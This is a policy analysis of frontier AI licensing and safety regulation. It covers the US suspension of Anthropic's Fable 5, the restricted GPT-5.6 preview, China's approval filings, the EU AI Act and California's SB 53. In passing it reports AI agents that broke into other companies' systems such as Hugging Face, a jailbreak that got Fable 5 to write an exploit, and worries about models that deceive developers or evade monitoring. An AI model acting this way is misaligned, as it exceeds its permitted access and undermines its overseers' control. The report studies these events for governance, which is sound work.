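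At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own employees, access to either model. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

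Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

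Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used other models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the department offered no technical evidence against it.

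The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick issued a letter letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

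By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged harmless programming requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and staff and computing power for government tests.

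These commitments are legally voluntary, but Anthropic made them while it needed the government's permission to sell its best products. It was unclear which changes had persuaded officials to lift the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Another developer in the same position would therefore have to guess what to offer.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

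Two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. In OpenAI's own tests on two web browsers, the strongest version had found bugs and some components of an attack but had not built a complete, working attack by itself.

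The broad release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", a phrase that fits a licence better than a voluntary test.

No law barred OpenAI from launching in June. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the company had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier and understood the threat. The timing makes this plausible, though OpenAI also had a reason to cooperate because it was helping officials develop the framework for future releases.

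### What export law can restrict

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department usually does this through public rules. It can also require an individual company to get a licence for particular transactions by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

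Export law applies inside the United States through the *deemed export* rule. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China. An export order can therefore cover a foreign student in the United States as well as a company abroad.

It does not cover American citizens or permanent residents, who lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. The department achieved a domestic ban without having the power to order one, and it might not be able to do so again if developers start checking users' nationality.

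The order's legality is doubtful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. The department issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export control, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators think it lacks that power now.

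The department could reply that access lets foreign rivals copy a model by *distillation*, asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this argument, because programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude finished programs.

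The order was also very broad for the legal grounds that Lutnick cited. He relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second applies to a Canadian law firm, for example. Mayer Brown accepts that Fable 5's reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but calls a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world unprecedented.

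Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to decide whether access to a model is an export. An earlier Just Security article predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any compulsory permit system that lacked plausible statutory backing. The department claimed to have that backing, and Fable 5 stayed offline until the department itself lifted the controls.

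Export controls are less useful against open-weight models because the rules exempt software that is already widely available. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only if officials apply them at the right points.

### Is this licensing in practice?

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and also wrote its article, but some on the right agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the June order really created an involuntary licensing regime.

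This was literally true of Fable 5 for 18 days, because giving it to a foreigner without a licence was unlawful. It isn't literally true of the voluntary framework, because a developer that ignores the framework may still launch. Conner's argument depends on the threat of another letter from the Commerce Department, and on how closely the arrangement resembles an ordinary licensing system.

The most obvious difference is that no single authority decides. The NSA's director determines which models are covered, White House offices negotiated with OpenAI, and Lutnick acted against Anthropic without review by other agencies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the law did not require such a review. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this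 did not protect it from another agency's order three days after launch.

A developer can't easily prepare for the decision either, because the NSA's threshold is classified. The government may have a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, but officials don't have to reach a decision by then. The export order had no end date. Both companies waited less than three weeks, which is quick for a regulator, but they couldn't have known that in advance.

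The department's letter to Anthropic became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. Companies also have no proper way to appeal. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers, as Legion LegalTech did, but that is slow and expensive, and the product may be out of date in six months.

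Conner is therefore right about the pressure on the largest developers, but "licensing" in some ways suggests more safeguards than they have. A company applying to sell a medicine knows what evidence to submit and can contest a refusal. American AI developers are legally freer to launch, but they have much less protection if an official objects. The arrangement is closer to an emergency power whose conditions are not available to anyone outside government.

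It is harder to say how often officials would use this power. In the only publicly known case, they forced one company to withdraw models, but "is informed" letters are private and an informal request may leave no record. In September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from British testers, so informal pressure continued after the summer.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. The James Madison Institute fears that officials could demand concessions on what models may say. Neither offers evidence that either abuse has happened, but the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the June order was part of the same dispute. Publishing a reason for the order would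 have helped both the government and the company.

### The case for discretion

The White House denies that it oversees AI models and said that doing so would be overreach with "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The White House presents the June order as a way to strengthen American cyber defences without slowing the industry.

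Discretion has advantages. As in Britain, officials can revise their tests faster than legislators can amend a law. Secret tests are harder for developers to train for, and attackers could use published results to choose a model. A short delay also gives defenders a head start.

Critics accept some of this. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order has the right structure but should have been compulsory.

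But the need to keep the tests secret doesn't justify hiding the procedure, because officials could publish who makes each decision, how long it may take and how a company can contest it without revealing any test questions.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that a White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

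The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement that month under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. But in early November the White House's cyber office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

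No public version of the framework had appeared by 5 December, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or, as Conner notes, whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Britain has a direct interest in the answer because it lost access to new American models for 17 days in the autumn.

Conner wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. In August he named the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. Such a law would let the government act as quickly as it did in June, but would require it to give its reasons and defend them before a judge.

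## China's approval of AI services before release

In China, a company that wants to offer the public its own chatbot needs a filing number from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which issues one only after officials test the chatbot. American developers need no such permission by law, whatever pressure officials put on them. The CAC had approved 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to its latest notice of approvals, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). China's is the largest working system of approval before release, but its tests mostly check for content that Chinese law forbids.

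### Who has to file

Seven Chinese central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot or image generator open to the public.

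The measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, and let AI agents run its research, without filing anything. The rules would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, even if a Chinese company had run them. The system also excludes military research and Chinese companies' operations abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*.

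The measures also cover foreign services, and China is better placed than Britain to enforce its rules against them because it controls its connections to the outside internet. The CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice can mean blocking it. A foreign company that wants Chinese customers has to file, just as Chinese companies do. Apple's AI features for the iPhone were registered in July 2026, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China*. Apple completed another filing for tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

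### One filing, from application to public listing

The Guangzhou government's guide for applicants, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out six steps for a local company that wants to launch a chatbot it has trained.

1. The company notifies the provincial cyberspace office and gets a filing form.
2. It gathers its documents, including a description of the training data, the rules its data labellers followed, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
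3. It assesses the chatbot itself, writes a security assessment report and creates test accounts for officials.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. Provincial officials check the documents and run safety tests. If the chatbot fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits it again. If it passes, the province sends the application to the CAC in Beijing.
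6. The CAC reviews the documents and the technology again. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company must display the model's name and number in the product. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) names DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among the services on the list.

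The company has to supply some test accounts with its extra content filters on and others with them off, which lets officials see what the model produces without the filters. Britain's AI Security Institute gets comparable access only when a developer agrees.

An app that calls an approved model directly needs only a registration with the local office, not a security assessment report. Local offices had registered 955 such apps by the end of October. The developer may also have to file its algorithm with the CAC, a "dual filing" that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

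### Is a filing a licence?

Chinese law calls the procedure a filing, not a permit. The measures borrow it from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which give a company ten working days after launch to file. Scholars have disagreed about how the procedure works in practice. Bit Wise quotes both sides in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an account based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding their acceptance until a model satisfied them.

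The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan, at least for companies that launch their own models, because they receive the number only after two rounds of technical review. Zhang's description fits the lighter local registration better. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again. But the company is kept off the market while it keeps trying, even if that takes a year.

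### What the tests measure

The pass marks come from a national standard in force since November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Companies including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard is formally only recommended, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing, so applicants have good reason to follow it.

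| What is tested | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of prohibited content |

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

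The third test makes it harder for a chatbot to pass by refusing everything. Its questions must cover topics such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that changes the subject whenever someone mentions politics should fail. To pass, the model has to discuss these topics without saying anything forbidden.

The standard's 31 risks do not include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Some dangerous answers would still count against a model, since instructions for a bomb might come under terrorism and advice on poisoning someone under harm to health. But the test checks a model's answers to questions, not what it can do, and the standard has nothing like the AI Security Institute's simulated networks or its trials with novices. It requires companies to check their models for hidden backdoors and guard against malicious inputs, but this mainly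 protects the service from attackers.

The pass mark would also be far too low for a catastrophic risk. The bank of risky questions must contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the political and discrimination risks. If 50 of a bank's 2,000 questions were on terrorism, a model could give an unacceptable answer to all 50 and lose only 2.5 percentage points, because the standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but one good set of instructions for making a virus could be enough to cause a disaster.

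Officials don't publish their own tests, which may cover more than the standard does. All the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the main concern. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

### Official thinking about catastrophic risk

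Chinese officials have acknowledged these dangers in writing. A 2024 document that preceded the standard and had the same title, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, told providers to do further safety work on their own. It urged them to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make weapons, but it set no tests for these abilities.

The committee behind the standard went much further in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the framework added the risk of AI being misused for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a scheme for grading risks by severity. It also showed growing concern about loss of control, while keeping the Communist Party's usual focus on content. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun,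 a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect, among other things, the "long-term survival of humanity".

The framework is guidance, however, and a company doesn't need to meet it to get a filing number. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says the new version updates the list of risks and adjusts the recommended measures, but doesn't mention a new approval test.

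Binding law has changed more slowly. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to support AI research and monitor AI's risks more closely, but doesn't say which abilities would be too dangerous to release. The main new AI rules of 2026 cover services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a lawyers' survey of the field, treats them as the latest in a series of rules for particular kinds of application, which began with recommendation algorithms in 2022. Such rules suit companion chatbots well, but a general-purpose model's ability to hack isn't limited to one application.

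At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that "AI is always under human control", according to Xinhua's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). Andy Burnham used very similar words four months later. Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a reference to American restrictions on selling chips to China. A speech by Xi carries more weight with Chinese officials than a minister's speech does in Britain, so this one could lead to new tests. But he spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" without naming any, and he announced no new duty for developers.

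### Open-weight models

In the same speech, Xi said that countries should "encourage open source", and the 2023 measures do little to stop Chinese companies from publishing their models' weights. The measures regulate services that generate content for the public, and offering weights for download is not obviously such a service. If it isn't, a developer that publishes its weights and also runs a chatbot has to file only for the chatbot.

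China instead regulates what companies do with the weights after release. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, Sabio's guide for foreign companies, says that a business needs the full filing if it adapts an open-weight model or runs its own copy for the Chinese public. This lets officials review a tutoring app in Shanghai, but not a criminal's use of a downloaded copy or anyone's use of the model abroad.

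The approval system has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing models that are good at hacking, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Framework 2.0 recognises the risk that people will abuse open models, but publishing them also helps Chinese developers gain users around the world. Beijing has so far given more weight to gaining users.

### Lessons for a frontier AI licence

The CAC approved 446 services in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and another 497 in the first ten months of 2026. Approvals rose from 48 in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), to 133 in September and October. These figures are a reasonable answer to the simplest version of a common argument against licensing, that a regulator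 could not keep up with the industry.

That increase could mean that officials are more efficient, more companies are applying or reviews are less thorough. The CAC doesn't publish rejections or the number of applications waiting, so outsiders can't tell which. In 2024 one lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling with the volume and considering thorough reviews only for high-risk models.

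Another reason the CAC can manage these numbers is that its tests are easy to run. Marking a thousand answers takes much less expertise than finding out whether a model can break into a company's network. A frontier licensing authority would have far fewer models to assess, perhaps a few dozen a year, but each would need weeks of work by people who are hard to hire. The Chinese system is therefore better evidence that a government can process many applications than that it can assess how dangerous a model is.

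Even with these simple tests, ChinaTalk puts the usual wait for approval at two to five months, though it varies a lot. At the recent pace of progress in cyber ability, the frontier would advance considerably during a five-month wait. The wait would be much more damaging if it applied to every update, but the public registry tracks families of models, with DeepSeek's V3 and R1 in a single entry. The standard has companies reassess a model themselves after an important update. That is a sensible way to save time on content rules, but it would be a serious gap in a frontier licence, because a new version can be much better at hacking than the one officials tested.

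China's developers have stayed within months of the American frontier under this system, so approval before release evidently doesn't have to cripple an industry. Their progress is weak evidence about the effects of a licence to *train* models, like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, because Chinese developers need no approval for training, internal use or, on the ordinary reading of the rules, publishing weights.

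Neither China nor countries without licensing have had an AI catastrophe, so its absence in China is not evidence that the approval system prevents one. The CAC doesn't publish rejections, so outsiders can't point to a dangerous model that it stopped. The system could still be useful if Beijing decided to test for these dangers. Officials already get access to models before launch, including versions without filters, and can withhold approval. Adding a test of hacking ability would be much easier than building such a system from nothing, although the test would need to cover unreleased models and open weights to do much good.

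The Chinese case also gives some support to critics who fear that a licensing authority would interfere with what models say. China designed its system to control speech, so licensing in a democracy would not necessarily have the same effect. But officials who can delay a launch because a model has a dangerous ability could also delay it because they dislike the model's answers, and a company waiting to release a product has a strong incentive to comply. A licensing law elsewhere would therefore need to list the dangers that officials may consider and let companies appeal to a court.

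## Safety duties without a licence: the European Union and California

A developer can release a frontier model in the European Union or California without government permission, which a public chatbot in China needs. But the developer must by law assess the model's dangers and tell officials when something goes seriously wrong. Britain has no equivalent duties. The EU's law is more demanding than California's, which relies mostly on publicity. Since August 2026, EU officials have been able to order a developer to change a model or take it off the market.

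### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This total includes the computing used to refine the model later and to generate artificial training data. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as test results and the number of users. The threshold therefore mainly determines whether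 the developer or the Commission has the burden of proof.

The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

### The duties and the code of practice

A developer of a model with systemic risk has four extra duties. It must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it, and it must assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion.

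The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Under its safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework, decides how much risk is acceptable and tests each model against that limit before release. It has to consider four dangers in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It must normally bring in outside evaluators, and it sends the AI Office a report on the model.

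The company chooses its own limit, as under the Seoul commitments, but here the AI Office can read and challenge the company's reasoning.

The code also sets deadlines for the duty to report "without undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects them to meet the code's three chapters in some other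 way.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

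These are roughly the powers that the Commons business committee wants for a British regulator.

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", but it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how they test for cyber risks and what happens when a model breaches containment (Mondaq (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the office decided these were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

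In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In late November it was still gathering information, so nobody yet knows how it would use its stronger powers.

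The office's capacity is a fair concern. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), compared with more than 100 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaigners and researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. A small office with legal powers can still learn a lot, because companies risk fines for false answers, but it needs enough experts to recognise when an answer is false.

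It's also unclear how far the Act applies inside a laboratory. Its duties attach to models on the EU market, and it generally exempts research and testing before a model gets there. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and the systemic-risk duties apply from then on. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Act covers agents that escape from an internal test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the duty. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident.

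### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since late July 2026, delayed large parts of the AI Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028 (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). From December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

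It eased regulation of high-risk uses but left the frontier duties and their enforcement date unchanged. If anything, it strengthened the AI Office by making it responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) explains that the office also gained oversight of some systems built on those models, including ones inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

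### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A year earlier, he had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Like the EU, California counts the computation used to refine a model after its initial training. Most of the duties fall on *large frontier developers*, companies that have trained such a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses *catastrophic risk*, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

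A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks and how it protects its model weights. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release. That rule would have settled the argument over Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if the model was above the threshold. The developer must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The public does not see these summaries.

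The attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can sue a company for breaking its own framework, and this may be the law's most useful provision. Under the Seoul commitments, the only consequence of breaking a framework was bad publicity. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The law also bars companies from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal channel for reports.

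The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005%, which is too small on its own to change a decision about a flagship model. The risk of a public lawsuit probably matters more.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | Any | Full duties above $500 million in revenue |
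| Main audience for safety reports | The AI Office | The public |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes, in serious cases | No |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation |

Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it, for example by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

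California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting in the final version of SB 53, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Under the law, a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer must be reported only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The brief recommends extending reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also criticises the EU's system, which doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learned with one another.

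California may soon go much further. In November 2026 Newsom's administration published recommendations for state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a milder shutdown rule two years earlier. If adopted, these proposals would turn California's disclosure law into a stricter regime than the EU's.

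### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is close to California's SB 53 because she and the legislature agreed to rewrite it on that model. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. But it gives them 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The version that legislators first passed would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the rewrite removed that ban. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

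CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has "actively opposed" state rules on frontier AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law. That takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling, and neither has displaced California's law or New York's. In November 2026 California was still putting SB 53 into practice, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argued that the state's choices would affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

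### One model, two thresholds

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the word-pieces in the training data. The six comes from how training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so the formula needs the *active* parameters, not the total.

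Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

This training compute is 2.4 times the EU's threshold but less than a quarter of California's. In the EU, the developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 would not apply to the model. To reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 83 trillion tokens or extensive further training.

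Efficient developers can stay below both the EU's and California's compute thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, a leading open-weight model when it came out in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

### What Anthropic's figures mean for the thresholds

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many considerably less. Some of the models below that line had advanced the frontier. The figure includes training after the initial stage, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Before the disclosure, outsiders had to guess how much computing each model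 used, so defenders of the 10²⁶ line could say that it covered the models that mattered.

This is a serious problem for California's threshold, because SB 53 ties launch reports and incident reports to individual models. Anthropic could therefore release one of the world's best models without owing either report. The company probably remains a large frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough. A commenter in the same discussion points out that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

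Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). He may be right, but a lower threshold alone wouldn't necessarily have made the incident reportable, because nobody was injured.

McCandlish also said that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June, and that the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. Anthropic deserves some credit for recommending it anyway, though it already has to meet the EU's version.

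Lowering the threshold would help only for a while, because the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. If it halved every year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and fall below the EU's threshold the year after. The EU's threshold also covers models that are no longer dangerous by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, was above it, but GPT-4 is no longer a frontier model.

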